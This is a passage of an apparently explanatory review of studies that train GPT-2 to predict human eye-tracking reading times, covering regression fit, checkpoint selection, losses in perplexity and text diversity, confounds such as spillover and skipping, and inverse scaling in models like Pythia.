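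Fitting a separate regression to each sentence therefore allows the scale, sign, constant and adjustments for frequency and length to differ between sentences. That is four free parameters per sentence, or 3,920 for the 980 training sentences from Dundee, which contain only about 20,900 words. The constant also absorbs differences between whole sentences, so if readers are slow throughout a difficult sentence, raising all of its surprisals equally earns no reward.

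### How much of the correlation is chance?

Short sentences also produce correlations by chance. A 20-word sentence has 20 leftover surprisals, but only 17 of them can vary freely once the three baseline predictors are removed. If surprisal were unrelated to reading time, the expected r² would be 1/17, or about 6%. In a five-word sentence, it would be 1/2. In a four-word sentence, the shortest that Kiegeland and colleagues kept, the four coefficients can normally match all four reading times exactly, so there is no error left for training to reduce.

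The table compares these chance values with the small GPT-2's performance before training. The last column is a rough estimate that assumes the true correlation is the same in every sentence and the noise in different words is independent.

| Corpus | Leftover variance explained across the corpus | Expected r² from chance alone in a sentence of average length | Share of sentences with a negative slope |
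|---|---|---|---|
| Dundee | 1.5% | 5.5% | 30% |
| Provo | 4.2% | 5.9% | 20% |
| ZuCo | 2.8% | 7.0% | 26% |

In all three corpora, chance contributes more to the r² of an average sentence than the real relation does. In a sizeable minority of sentences, chance reverses the relation, and training then strengthens the reversed relation. Word 5 in the worked example took 30 milliseconds longer to read than predicted. Training raises its surprisal if the slope is 12, which is the correct direction under surprisal theory, but lowers it if the slope is −12, even though the reading time is the same.

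Much of this averages out, which limits the damage. In a least-squares regression with independent, equally large noise, the error in the slope is uncorrelated with the remaining prediction errors. Over many fresh sentences, slopes that are too high or too low therefore don't systematically change the direction of training. The average training signal is the average slope, which is positive, multiplied by the prediction errors that recur for similar words.

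But training on Provo repeated the same few sentences dozens of times, so the model could learn their accidental correlations. That would raise the reward on the training sentences without helping on new ones, so only the results on held-out text can show whether training worked.

### What narrows the range of solutions?

Among models with the same reward, training is more likely to reach some than others. It starts from GPT-2, whose surprisals are already positively related to reading times across a corpus, and moves in small steps. To reverse that relation across the corpus, training would have to pass through a point where surprisal didn't help predict reading times, and the reward would normally fall on the way. In Kiegeland and colleagues' experiments, the surprisal coefficient on test data was positive and tended to rise.

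GPT-2 also uses the same parameters for every sentence, so it can't easily double the surprisals in one sentence and reverse them in the next. It is also unlikely to move 40% of the probability to "negotiate" in one context without changing its predictions elsewhere. The shared parameters and the small steps give reason to expect sensible solutions, but the reward itself doesn't prevent bad ones.

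The drift penalty is the only part of the objective that depends on the words that did not occur. Suppose training moved a tenth of the probability in every context to one absurd word. The KL divergence would be −ln 0.9, or about 0.105 nats. At the strongest setting, λ = 500, the penalty would be 53 squared milliseconds. That is nearly as much as surprisal contributes, which is 1.5% of an average squared error of 4,000, or 60. In the main experiments λ was zero, so the change would not have been penalized.

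Yoshida and colleagues changed the objective to fit the coefficients to many sentences at once and penalize the model when these coefficients move away from their values before training. They added the penalty because the model could otherwise improve its predictions by inflating the coefficients. Doubling the surprisals would halve the surprisal coefficient, and reversing them would flip its sign, so both changes now lower the score. Adding a multiple of word length to every surprisal also lowers the score, because it shifts the coefficient for length. The new objective removes much of the model's freedom to rescale or reverse the surprisals, but it still uses only the probabilities of the words that people read.

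## What did the first experiments gain, and what did the model lose?

Training GPT-2 on reading times improved its predictions of reading times for new sentences but made it worse at predicting text. Kiegeland and colleagues presented both results in November 2024 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. GPT-2 was already five years old by then, and the largest version they trained is tiny by current standards, so these first results may not carry over to newer models.

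### Gains on new sentences from the same corpus

The table covers models trained and tested on the same corpus. The percentages show how much surprisal explains, before and after training, of the variance that word length and frequency leave unexplained. They are converted from the published fits with the formula in the previous section. The increase in reading-time fit is in brackets.

| Model | Dundee | Provo | ZuCo |
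|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1.5% → 2.2% (+43%) | 4.2% → 5.2% (+25%) | 2.8% → 4.4% (+61%) |
| Medium | 1.4% → 1.8% (+33%) | 4.0% → 4.6% (+16%) | 2.7% → 3.8% (+42%) |
| Large | 1.3% → 1.9% (+55%) | 3.3% → 4.7% (+45%) | 2.3% → 4.2% (+81%) |

The increases look large because the starting values are small. For the small GPT-2 on Dundee, the typical prediction error fell by about 0.3%, which would reduce an error of 63 milliseconds to 62.8. Even the 81% gain on ZuCo reduced the typical error by about 1%. Much of the remaining variance is noise that no model could predict. Kiegeland and colleagues don't estimate how much, so it is unclear how close the trained models came to the best possible fit.

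The large GPT-2 gained the most on every corpus, but it started with the lowest fit. After training, the small GPT-2 still had the highest fit on all three corpora. Training narrowed its lead over the large version but widened its lead over the medium one.

These tests are fairly lenient, because the test sentences came from the same texts as the training sentences and the same people read both. Suppose readers were slow on an unusual name that appears throughout a newspaper article. A model could learn this from the training sentences and better predict reading times on the test sentences, without learning anything about reading in general.

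### Choosing the best checkpoint on the test set

The published gains are also somewhat too high because Kiegeland and colleagues reported the highest fit each model reached on the test set during training. They scored each model every 50 steps, which gave about 100 checkpoints per run. Fit fluctuates between checkpoints, so the highest score would normally be above the starting value even if training had no effect on average. In that case, if the 100 scores fluctuated independently with a standard deviation of 3% of the starting value, the highest would on average be 7.5% above it. Neighbouring checkpoints are similar, so the real inflation from fluctuations of that size would be smaller. The usual remedy is to choose the checkpoint using separate validation data and score only that checkpoint on the test set.

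Rajabi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Amplified Early Stopping Bias*, found that using the evaluation data to choose when to stop training can inflate results severely, especially with small datasets. Some networks appeared to score above 90% on random data, on a measure where guessing gives 50%. Fregonara (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, studied the related practice of using test data to choose training settings. On two standard classification benchmarks, this did inflate results, but often by little compared with other noise, and it didn't change which models ranked highest. Reading-time corpora are small (the Provo test set has only 54 sentences), so they are closer to the small datasets that worried Rajabi and colleagues.

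Kiegeland and colleagues ran a control that gives a direct estimate of the inflation. They trained models on random numbers with the same mean and standard deviation as the real reading times, then tested them on real times. This training mostly made the fit worse, but the highest fit was still above the starting value in 19 of the 27 combinations of model size, training corpus and test corpus. The average gain was 2.4% and the largest was 9.1%.

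The control may understate the problem. When fit falls steadily, only the first few checkpoints have a chance of exceeding the starting value, whereas all 100 have a chance when fit stays level.

On the other hand, the published standard errors imply that Kiegeland and colleagues averaged the curves of three runs and then took the highest point of the average. This leaves less room for chance than picking the best checkpoint of each run. In one control, fit went from 0.63 to 0.67 hundredths of a nat, with a standard error of 0.23 across runs. If each run had contributed its own maximum, none could have been below the starting value of 0.63, and the standard error could not have exceeded about 0.04.

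### Do the gains carry over to other corpora?

Testing on a different corpus is stricter because both the texts and the readers are new. The table shows the increase in fit for each combination, with the increase obtained with random reading times in brackets.

| Trained on | Tested on | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provo | Dundee | 29.9% (5.7%) | 24.2% (0.0%) | 23.3% (3.8%) |
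| ZuCo | Dundee | 16.6% (0.0%) | 11.1% (1.3%) | 9.1% (0.9%) |
| Dundee | Provo | 17.8% (0.0%) | 4.9% (0.6%) | 31.4% (0.0%) |
| ZuCo | Provo | 2.0% (0.0%) | 6.5% (1.7%) | 2.1% (2.4%) |
| Dundee | ZuCo | 24.5% (6.5%) | 12.0% (0.2%) | 36.6% (0.0%) |
| Provo | ZuCo | 20.1% (9.1%) | 5.7% (0.0%) | 15.0% (3.2%) |

In 17 of the 18 combinations, real reading times produced a larger gain than random ones. All nine gains within a corpus also exceeded their controls, so selection can't explain the results as a whole. But six of the 18 gains are no larger than the 9.1% that random times reached in one combination, so they are weak evidence on their own. Three of these six come from training on ZuCo and testing on Provo, where no model size had a convincing gain.

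Some larger gains are also uncertain. The large GPT-2 trained on Dundee gained 31.4% on Provo, or 0.52 hundredths of a nat, but its final fit had a standard error of 0.37. Kiegeland and colleagues note that fit on Provo did not rise consistently during training on either of the other corpora, so the values reported for Provo may be temporary peaks.

The standard errors cover only the variation between three runs, each trained on a different random sample of sentences. They don't include the error from which sentences happened to be in the test set. A rough calculation that treats words as independent puts that error at about 0.3 hundredths of a nat for the small GPT-2 trained and tested on Provo, where the gain was 0.53 hundredths. The Dundee and ZuCo test sets are 18 and 7 times as large as Provo's. For the small GPT-2 trained and tested on either of them, the same calculation gives an error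 of about a sixth of the gain.

The most convincing transfer is from Provo to Dundee. Training on 56 sentences from Provo improved predictions for more than 20,000 words of Dundee's newspaper text. The gain was 70% as large as the gain from training on 980 Dundee sentences for the small GPT-2, and 74% as large for the medium one. Provo's reading times are less noisy because they average over 84 readers instead of 10, which may have helped. Still, 56 sentences can't teach a model much about which words newspaper readers expect, so the models probably learned a fairly general adjustment.

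### Could a simpler adjustment achieve the same?

One general adjustment is temperature scaling, which flattens a model's predictions with a single number and no training. *Temperature-scaling surprisal estimates improve fit to human reading times* reports that it improved fit on Dundee by 22.5% for the small GPT-2, 42.0% for the medium and 39.9% for the large. Training on reading times improved fit by 43%, 33% and 55%, respectively. The figures are only roughly comparable because the studies used different regressions. Both studies picked the best setting using the same data on which they reported the gain.

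In this rough comparison, two of the three model sizes did better when trained thousands of times on reading data than when only the temperature was changed, and the third did worse. Kiegeland and colleagues did not compare their models with a temperature-scaled GPT-2, which would be the natural baseline.

Most of the benefit of temperature scaling came from words that GPT-2 splits into several pieces, which tend to be long, rare words and names. Flatter predictions usually make each piece less probable, and the surprisals of the pieces add up, so these words gain the most surprisal. The improvement might therefore be an artefact of how GPT-2 splits words rather than a sign that people's expectations are more evenly spread than GPT-2's predictions. If training on reading times leads to a similar adjustment, the same doubt applies to its gains.

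The models can't have learned only to make flatter predictions. Flatter predictions make generated text more varied, but most of the trained models wrote more repetitive text than the original GPT-2.

### What changed in the regression?

When Kiegeland and colleagues fitted the regression to test data, the coefficient for surprisal tended to rise during training and the coefficient for length tended to fall. The coefficient for frequency fell on Dundee and ZuCo but rose on Provo. These patterns were clearest when the training and test sentences came from the same corpus.

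Kiegeland and colleagues take the rising surprisal coefficient as a sign that surprisal became a better predictor. This is partly right, since a stronger correlation raises the coefficient if the spread of the surprisals stays the same. For the small GPT-2 on Dundee, the improvement in fit would account for a rise of about 19%. But the coefficient also rises if all surprisals shrink, which doesn't improve the predictions, so the improvement in fit is better evidence than the coefficient.

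The falling length coefficient is similarly ambiguous. It would fall if the model learned to give longer words more surprisal, because surprisal would then account for some of the reading time that length accounted for before. That change would not improve the predictions either.

### Other measures of reading time

Kiegeland and colleagues repeated the experiments with total reading time, which includes return visits to a word. Even before training, surprisal predicted total reading time better than it predicted gaze duration, and training raised the fit within each corpus by 19% to 87%. The approach therefore doesn't depend on gaze duration.

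The results for first fixation duration were erratic. Before training, surprisal barely predicted first fixation durations in Dundee, with a fit below 0.1 hundredths of a nat. After training on Dundee, the fit rose to 0.14 for the small GPT-2 and 0.12 for the medium, but to 1.21 (standard error 0.47) for the large, about 15 times its starting value. The large model's fit also rose from 1.29 to 5.07 (standard error 1.77) on Provo and from 0.20 to 1.37 on ZuCo.

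Standard errors this large mean that the three runs gave very different results, so the averages are a poor guide to a typical run. Kiegeland and colleagues don't explain the jump. The model may have learned to predict skipping. If skips count as zeros in the averages, a word's "first fixation duration" depends heavily on how many readers looked at it. Readers skip short words much more often than long ones, and a linear adjustment for length may not fully account for this. A model could then improve the fit by giving certain short words unusually low surprisals, even if readers didn't find them especially predictable.

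The large GPT-2 was also unstable on Dundee when the target was total reading time or random numbers. Its results and the text it generated varied widely between runs.

### What the models lost

The losses are harder to quantify than the gains because Kiegeland and colleagues show most of them only in graphs. Perplexity on the test sentences was generally higher at the checkpoint with the best reading-time fit than before training. In a later study by Yoshida and colleagues, the small GPT-2's perplexity rose from 53 to 80 on one corpus. They describe the losses in the two studies as comparable in size.

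Kiegeland and colleagues also tested the trained models on two standard benchmarks:

- **BLiMP** tests grammar with pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". A model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Accuracy generally fell slightly.
- **LAMBADA** tests the use of long contexts. A model has to predict the last word of a short narrative, which people find easy if they have read the whole passage but not if they have read only the final sentence. Scores tended to fall slightly here too. Training used one sentence at a time, so nothing in the reward encouraged the models to keep this ability.

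Earlier studies had found that training on eye movements or brain recordings can improve a model's performance on language tasks. Kiegeland and colleagues looked for such an improvement and didn't find one.

They then had the models continue 500 news articles from the first three words, for up to 50 words or word pieces, and measured the share of distinct words in each continuation. The original large GPT-2 scored 84.8%, or about 42 different words out of 50. After training on Dundee, it scored 67.1%, or about 34. This is the most striking drop in the main results but also the least reliable, because the scores varied by 14.7 percentage points across runs. That variation suggests that one run became extremely repetitive while the others changed little.

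The effect of training on Provo is smaller for some models but much more consistent:

| Model | Before training | Trained on Dundee | Trained on Provo | Trained on ZuCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 82.5% | 81.1% | 72.2% | 79.6% |
| Medium | 84.4% | 80.8% | 67.5% | 85.0% |
| Large | 84.8% | 67.1% | 68.9% | 84.6% |

All three models became clearly more repetitive after training on Provo, with variation of no more than two points across runs. Training on ZuCo had little or no effect on the medium and large models. A likely reason is that the models went through Provo's 56 sentences 89 times, but through ZuCo only 11 times. If so, the repetition comes from training too long on very little text rather than from learning from reading times.

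### How much does the drift penalty help?

Kiegeland and colleagues compared drift penalties with strengths of 0, 5, 50 and 500. Stronger penalties limited the change in the model's probabilities and the rise in its perplexity, but they also reduced the gain in reading-time fit. With the penalty at 500, the large GPT-2's gain on ZuCo fell from 81% to 35%. The penalty also reduced the loss on BLiMP without eliminating it.

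The cost was lower on unfamiliar texts:

| Test sentences | Average gain without a penalty | Average gain with the penalty at 500 |
|---|---|---|
| From the training corpus | 45% | 26% |
| From another corpus | 16% | 13% |

In seven of the 18 tests on another corpus, the gain was larger with the penalty than without it. The differences are often small enough to be chance, but the averages suggest that the penalty partly prevented learning that only helped on the training corpus. The penalty therefore seems to reduce the gain in predicting how people read new texts by less than the results within a corpus suggest.

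The penalty also made training more stable. Without it, the fit of the large GPT-2 on Dundee had a standard error of 0.09 hundredths of a nat. With the penalty at 500, the standard error was below 0.01. The share of different words in the model's generated text was then 82.4%, close to the original model's 84.8%.

A penalty on the average change in word probabilities evidently doesn't guarantee that a model's text stays as varied as before. The small GPT-2 generated more repetitive text with the penalty than without it on all three corpora, and so did the medium and large models on ZuCo.

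Kiegeland and colleagues also tested whether training on reading times makes a model distribute surprisal more evenly in the text it generates. According to the uniform information density hypothesis, people prefer to spread information evenly over an utterance, without stretches of very predictable words followed by very surprising ones. The researchers used a separate small model, Pythia-70m, to calculate the variance of surprisal in each continuation. Without a penalty, the variance mostly rose, so the text became less even. With the penalty at 500, the variance fell in every case except the large GPT-2 trained and tested on Dundee.

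Kiegeland and colleagues suggest that training on reading times might promote a more even distribution of surprisal. A simpler explanation is that the text became more predictable overall. For the large GPT-2 trained on ZuCo, the average surprisal of its text fell from 3.00 to 2.75, and the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) fell from 2.59 to 2.37 as the variance fell from 6.69 to 5.61. Both the average and the standard deviation fell by about 8%, so surprisal was no more even relative to its average than before. Relative to the average, surprisal did become more even for the medium GPT-2, but it became less even for the large and small ones after training on Provo. More repetitive text is also easier to predict, which may account for some of the change.

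### Does a closer match to readers make a model worse at predicting text?

Kiegeland and colleagues conclude from the rise in perplexity that bringing a model's output closer to human reading causes it to get worse at predicting the next word. Earlier studies had compared existing models and found inverse scaling, meaning that past a certain point, models better at predicting text fit reading times worse. Those comparisons can't establish a cause because the models also differ in size and training. Kiegeland and colleagues instead took one model and changed it to match readers better.

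In the experiments, this training raised both reading-time fit and perplexity, but the better fit may not have caused the higher perplexity. The two could be separate effects of the training, and perplexity might have risen just as much if the models had learned something unrelated to reading.

There is a mathematical reason to expect this. Take text generated by the original GPT-2, and let p₀ be the original model's probabilities and p_θ the trained model's. The increase in average surprisal on this text is

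average of [ −log p_θ(w|c) ] − average of [ −log p₀(w|c) ] = φ(θ),

where φ(θ) is the KL divergence used in the drift penalty. It can't be negative and is zero only if the probabilities stay the same, so any change to the model raises perplexity on such text, whatever the purpose of the change. A divergence of 0.1 nats raises it by about 11%.

Human-written text differs from GPT-2's, so some changes to the model, such as further training on similar text, lower its perplexity on human-written text. But GPT-2 already predicts that text fairly well, and most changes that aren't aimed at improving those predictions will make them worse.

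Experiments with other kinds of training suggest the same thing. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a language model on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools, then tested it on unrelated tasks. The more its answers on the new task diverged from the original model's, as measured by KL divergence, the more of its earlier abilities it lost. Divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in these losses, and 96% in a small image-recognition network where they could measure more precisely. The relation held for both training methods they compared.

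Divergence does not always predict a model's losses so well. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate link between greater divergence and greater loss on one dataset, but on another, models that diverged more tended to lose less of their ability to follow instructions. Each of these comparisons used only six models. There is better evidence that ordinary training on a new task can cause large losses. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) found very significant losses from a standard training method and nearly eliminated them with a KL penalty, though the model then learned the new task somewhat less well.

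The control with random reading times could have separated the two explanations, but Kiegeland and colleagues report only prediction error and reading-time fit for these runs, not perplexity. The control used the same models, sentences and number of steps, but gave the models nothing to learn about readers. If perplexity rose as much as with real reading times, the rise would be a general effect of training on this objective. If it rose much less, the causal claim would be stronger.

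The experiments with the drift penalty can't replace this comparison. A stronger penalty reduced both the gain in fit and the rise in perplexity, as the causal claim predicts. But the penalty works by limiting how far the model changes, which would reduce both even if neither caused the other.

Later work shows that a model's perplexity can rise without the model fitting human reading times any better. When Yoshida and colleagues trained GPT-2 on reading times for sentences with relative clauses, perplexity rose, and in most cases the fit to ordinary reading times fell.

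Temperature scaling provides some evidence for a real conflict between the two goals. GPT-2's original probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that words to which it gives a probability of 20% appear about 20% of the time. In *Temperature-scaling surprisal estimates improve fit to human reading times*, the temperature that best fitted reading times made the calibration error more than ten times as large. Changing one number can't make a model forget what it learned, so the better fit and the worse predictions both result from the change in temperature. At temperatures above about 3, however, the fit to reading times declined again while the predictions moved even further from the well-calibrated ones, so making a model worse at predicting text is not enough to make it more like a reader.

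The causal claim is plausible because people probably predict text less accurately than a large language model does, and a model that matched their expectations exactly would then have a higher perplexity. The 2024 experiments don't show how much of the rise in perplexity comes from this. A direct test would compare models trained on real reading times with models trained on random ones, after the probabilities of both had diverged equally far from the original GPT-2's. Any additional rise in perplexity with real reading times would then come from matching readers rather than from changing the model.

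## What besides predictability makes readers slow down?

Even after training, surprisal explained only a few percent of the variance in reading times that word length and frequency left unexplained. Noise and other influences on reading make up the rest. The reward doesn't distinguish these other influences from surprise, so a model can raise its reward by fitting any influence that the regression doesn't already account for and that the model can compute from the word and the text before it.

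### Word length and frequency

*Cognitive Processes of Probabilistic Prediction in Reading* finds that each extra character adds 5.9 milliseconds to gaze duration in the Provo corpus. Readers spend about 35 milliseconds longer on a ten-letter word than on an equally frequent four-letter one. The regression's terms for length and frequency already control for such differences.

Both terms are linear, though. If reading time rises steeply between two-letter and five-letter words and more slowly after that, a straight line fits poorly, and the model can increase its reward by giving words of some lengths more surprisal than others, whether or not readers expected them.

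### Spillover from the preceding word

Spillover is the slowdown that a difficult word causes on the words after it. The regression that Kiegeland and colleagues used has no term for it. Suppose a model starts out giving each word the same probability that readers do, and that readers spend 200 milliseconds on every word, plus 4 for each bit of the word's own surprisal and 2 for each bit of the preceding word's surprisal. To keep the example simple, the regression leaves out length and frequency and predicts reading time from the word's own surprisal alone.

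| Word | Surprisal for the readers (bits) | Reading time (ms) | Predicted time (ms) | Actual minus predicted (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She | 4 | 216 | 228 | −12 |
| poured | 8 | 240 | 243 | −3 |
| retsina | 14 | 272 | 266 | +6 |
| into | 2 | 236 | 220 | +16 |
| glasses | 7 | 232 | 239 | −7 |

Readers found "into" easy to predict and gave it a probability of 1/4. But they were still processing "retsina", so they spent 16 milliseconds longer on "into" than the regression predicts. Raising the surprisal of "into" from 2 bits to 5 reduces the average squared error from 98 to 29. A model that gives "into" a probability of 1/32 therefore gets a much higher reward, even though the original model matched the readers' expectations exactly.

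If the regression also included the preceding word's surprisal, it would fit all five times perfectly, and the model would gain nothing by changing the surprisal of "into". For this reason, Yoshida and colleagues included the surprisal of the two preceding words during training. For evaluation, *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) also adds the length and frequency of those two words and lets every coefficient differ between readers.

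### Preview, skipping and eye movements

While their eyes rest on one word, readers also take in some of the next, as *Spanish Readers Skip Articles Regardless of Gender and Number Agreement* describes. This preview helps them read the next word faster. *Eyettention II* (Deng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) explains that a long word reduces this benefit because it pushes the next word further from the centre of vision, where sight is sharpest. A word that follows a long word should therefore take longer to read. GPT-2 has the preceding word in its context, so it could learn to give more surprisal to words that follow long ones.

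Eye movements also have their own timing, and the two best-known models of eye movements in reading differ in how closely they tie that timing to language. In E-Z Reader, the reader starts to plan the next eye movement once the current word seems familiar, so the time spent on a word depends on its difficulty. In SWIFT, an internal timer triggers eye movements, and a difficult word only delays it. SWIFT also has readers process several words at once, so the next word's difficulty could affect the time they spend on the current one. GPT-2 can't learn this effect directly, because it computes a word's surprisal before it receives the next word.

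Readers skip about one word in three, according to *Individual differences in word skipping during reading in English as L2*, and mostly for reasons other than predictability. *The influence of contextual constraint and word length on eye movement control* reports that Chinese readers skipped 57% of one-character words but only 11% of three-character words. They skipped 36% of words that were highly predictable from context and 32% of words that weren't. *Lexical Processing Strongly Affects Reading Times But Not Skipping During Natural Reading* found that word length and the distance from the previous fixation explained far more of the skipping in three large datasets than any measure of language processing did. For reading times, language processing explained more.

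This matters if the training averages count skips as zeros, as they seem to. *Cognitive Processes of Probabilistic Prediction in Reading* gives an average gaze duration of 224 milliseconds in Provo, while the average in Kiegeland and colleagues' data is 164. Counting 27% of the observations as zeros would explain the difference. In the Chinese study, if every look lasted 240 milliseconds, skipping alone would create a gap of 110 milliseconds between the short and the long words, but only about 10 between the two kinds of context. The regression has a length term, which absorbs much of the larger gap, but no term for where the eyes were before.

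A cleaner approach is to model whether readers skip a word separately from how long they look at it. *Reading Time Modeling with Pixel-Based Language Models* (2026) does this with data from 459 readers of several languages, excluding zeros from the reading times.

### Sentence ends, memory and anticipation

Readers may slow down on the last word of a sentence to finish interpreting it, an effect psycholinguists call wrap-up. Yoshida and colleagues therefore left final words out of the error that training minimizes. Kiegeland and colleagues don't mention excluding them. In a 20-word sentence, the final word is 5% of the data. GPT-2 can often predict that a sentence is about to end, so it could learn to assign higher surprisal to final words.

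Readers also have to retrieve earlier words from memory. In "The key that the guard lost was old", they must connect "was" to "key", and "guard" may interfere. Yoshida and colleagues found that their training did not reproduce reading difficulties that memory probably causes, so surprisal may absorb the effect of memory less easily than it absorbs spillover.

Readers anticipate a word before they see it, and their uncertainty about what it will be can affect reading whichever word follows. For example, "She bought a" leaves many possibilities open. Researchers measure this uncertainty with contextual entropy, which is missing from the regression. More surprising words tend to follow uncertain contexts, so the regression's estimate of the effect of surprisal can include the effect of uncertainty.

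Higher entropy can speed up reading or slow it down. Schuckart, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Executive resources shape the impact of language predictability across the adult lifespan*, found that when entropy was higher, younger adults read slightly faster if reading was their only task, but more slowly if they had a second task at the same time. Older adults read more slowly at higher entropy in both cases.

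### How much of the variation is noise?

Averaging over many readers and words reduces the random noise in reading times. If one reader's attention wanders on "into", the other 83 readers in the Provo corpus dilute the delay, and it won't recur in other sentences. How much noise remains depends on the number of readers.

The usual measure is reliability, the expected correlation between these averages and those of a second, equally large group reading the same text. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) explains that the highest correlation a model can reach with the data is the square root of the reliability. The largest share of variance it can explain is therefore the reliability itself, which researchers call the noise ceiling.

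Published averages allow a rough estimate of how reliable each word's average reading time is. In Provo, individual gaze durations have a standard deviation of 109 milliseconds, or about 136 if skips count as zeros. The averages for each word have a standard deviation of 78. The variance between readers on the same word is therefore about 136² − 78², or 12,400. Averaging over 84 readers reduces this to about 150, which is 2.5% of the variance of the averages, so the reliability is close to 0.98. Dundee has only 10 readers. If the variance between readers is the same there, noise accounts for about 1,240 of the averages' variance of 7,800, and the reliability is about 0.84.

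Word length and frequency explain none of the noise, so noise makes up a larger share of the variance that remains after accounting for them. If the regression's average squared error is about 4,000 in Dundee and 3,000 in Provo, noise is about 30% of the remaining variance in Dundee and 5% in Provo. A perfect model could then explain about 70% of the remaining variance in Dundee and 95% in Provo, compared with the 2.2% and 5.2% that the small GPT-2's surprisal explained after training.

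Much of the unexplained variation must therefore come from influences that affect different readers in the same way at the same word, so noise is not the main reason these percentages are so low. Some of these influences depend on how the text appeared on the screen, which lowers the ceiling for a model that has only the text. But a model can compute others from the text without learning which words are likely. *Artificial Neural Network Language Models Predict Human Brain Responses to Language* reports that even untrained language models predicted self-paced reading times well above chance.

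Averaging over more readers doesn't remove such influences. If "retsina" slows everyone down on "into", the delay is as large in an average over 84 readers as in an average over 10. Adding more sentences doesn't help either, because hard words slow readers on the next word throughout a corpus. With more data, the model can learn this pattern more accurately and build it into its probabilities.

### Differences between readers and tasks

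Averaging also hides real differences between people. *Language Proficiency Assessment from Eye Movements in Naturalistic Passage Reading* (2026) scored people's command of English as a second language from their eye movements. Scores from two random halves of the passages correlated at 0.93, about as well as two halves of a standard English test, so the way a person reads is evidently quite stable.

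Readers' goals also affect how fast they read. Jakobi and colleagues list datasets in which people read aloud, read under time limits or reread a text. Kiegeland and colleagues suggest people's predictions probably differ between skimming and proofreading. If so, the same text could train two different models, depending on the instructions readers received.

Schuckart and colleagues tested the effect of mental load. They had 175 people aged 18 to 85 read newspaper articles at their own pace. In some rounds, participants also had to compare each word's colour with that of the previous word or, in a harder version, the word two back. The harder task more than doubled reading times. The effect of surprisal, as a proportion of reading time, roughly halved for a participant of average age, judging by the published coefficients. A replication with 96 new participants again found a smaller effect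 under load.

The reduction is proportional, however, while the reading-time reward is in squared milliseconds. For one 14-word sentence, Schuckart and colleagues' model attributes these delays to surprisal:

| Reader | Reading only (ms) | With the harder task (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| 27 years old | 74 | 199 |
| 63 years old | 648 | 485 |

Load increased the effect of surprisal, measured in milliseconds, for the younger reader and reduced it for the older one. A single coefficient for surprisal therefore can't describe both readers, or even one reader with and without load.

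### Whose language model does an average describe?

Readers also differ in what they expect. Škrjanec and Demberg (2026), in *Language models that match reader experience are better predictors of reading times*, used eye-tracking data from 32 physics students and 43 biology students, who each read 12 short German textbook passages, six from each subject. They further trained one copy of a small German GPT-2 on physics articles and another on biology articles, but trained neither on reading times.

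They then compared three sources of surprisal. The general model had no extra training. The text-matched version used the physics model for physics passages and the biology model for biology passages. The reader-matched version used the physics model for physics students and the biology model for biology students, whatever the passage. The table shows how much each source raised the total log-likelihood of the reading times. Go-past time is the time from when the eyes first land on a word until they move past it, including any looks back at earlier text.

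| Measure | General model | Text-matched | Reader-matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze duration | 77.2 | 83.6 | 85.8 |
| Go-past time | 110.6 | 114.5 | 154.6 |
| Total reading time | 141.3 | 145.4 | 175.8 |

Matching the model to the reader clearly helped for the two later measures. For go-past time, the gain was 40% larger than with the general model. For gaze duration, Škrjanec and Demberg found no difference between matching the reader and matching the text. They chose the amount of training that worked best for the reader-matched version and reported the fit on the same data, which favours that version. But the text-matched fit hardly changed with the amount of training, so this choice probably explains little of the gap.

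Kiegeland and colleagues trained on reading times averaged over all readers, which may not describe any one reader. Suppose a biology student gives a technical term a probability of 1/4 and a physics student gives it 1/256. Its surprisal is 2 bits for the biology student and 8 for the physics student. If each bit slows both students by the same amount, their average reading time corresponds to 5 bits, or a probability of 1/32. Neither student gives the term that probability, and it is also well below the average of their two probabilities, which is about 1/8.

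The averaged surprisals may not match those of any possible language model. Suppose only two words can come next, and one student gives them probabilities of 90% and 10% while the other gives them 10% and 90%. The average surprisal of each word then corresponds to a probability of 30%, and the two add up to 60% instead of 100%. This shortfall is larger in contexts where readers disagree more, so the regression's constant can't fully absorb it.

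People who slow down more for each bit of surprisal also have more weight in the average reading time. In Schuckart and colleagues' example sentence, surprisal delayed the 63-year-old almost nine times as much as the 27-year-old when both were only reading. A model trained on the average of these two people's reading times would mostly learn the older reader's expectations.

Škrjanec and Demberg's results suggest that averaging across readers does limited harm when the target is gaze duration, at least among students of neighbouring sciences. Averaging is a bigger problem for total reading time, which Kiegeland and colleagues also used as a target. Training separate models for groups of readers with similar experience would reduce the problem, but each group would have even fewer readers to average over.

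## Which language models predict reading times best without being trained to?

Researchers have measured how well many language models fit reading times without being trained to. Because training on reading times improves this fit, the models that already fit well give an idea of where the training leads. The best-fitting models tend to be small or only briefly trained, and their predictions depend heavily on the last word or two. Most of them are not the models that predict text best.

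### When better models stopped fitting better

At first, models with lower perplexity predicted reading times better, but the trend later reversed, a pattern called inverse scaling. Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, date the reversal to about 2022, when researchers turned to larger models trained on far more text.

The earlier and later studies used different models, so it was unclear whether model size or the amount of training text caused the reversal. Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, separated the two using Pythia, a family of models trained on the same text in the same order. They tested eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, at many checkpoints during training. Each training step covered about 2 million tokens (words or word pieces), and full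 training covered about 300 billion. The reading times came from Dundee and from Natural Stories, a self-paced reading corpus of ten stories.

For most model sizes, the fit to reading times peaked after 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens, and then fell. At the peak, size made no systematic difference. By the end of training, every model fitted worse than the next smaller one. Oh and Schuler conclude that the amount of training text mainly caused the decline. Some even smaller models that they trained peaked later and then levelled off, apparently because they lacked the capacity to become too accurate.

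The figure of 2 billion is approximate. The public checkpoints on either side of the peak come from steps 512 and 2,000, so the true peak could be anywhere between about 1 and 4 billion tokens. Unlike the reading-time reward, Oh and Schuler's baseline leaves out word frequency, and they note that including it might move the peak.

### Chinese readers and brain recordings

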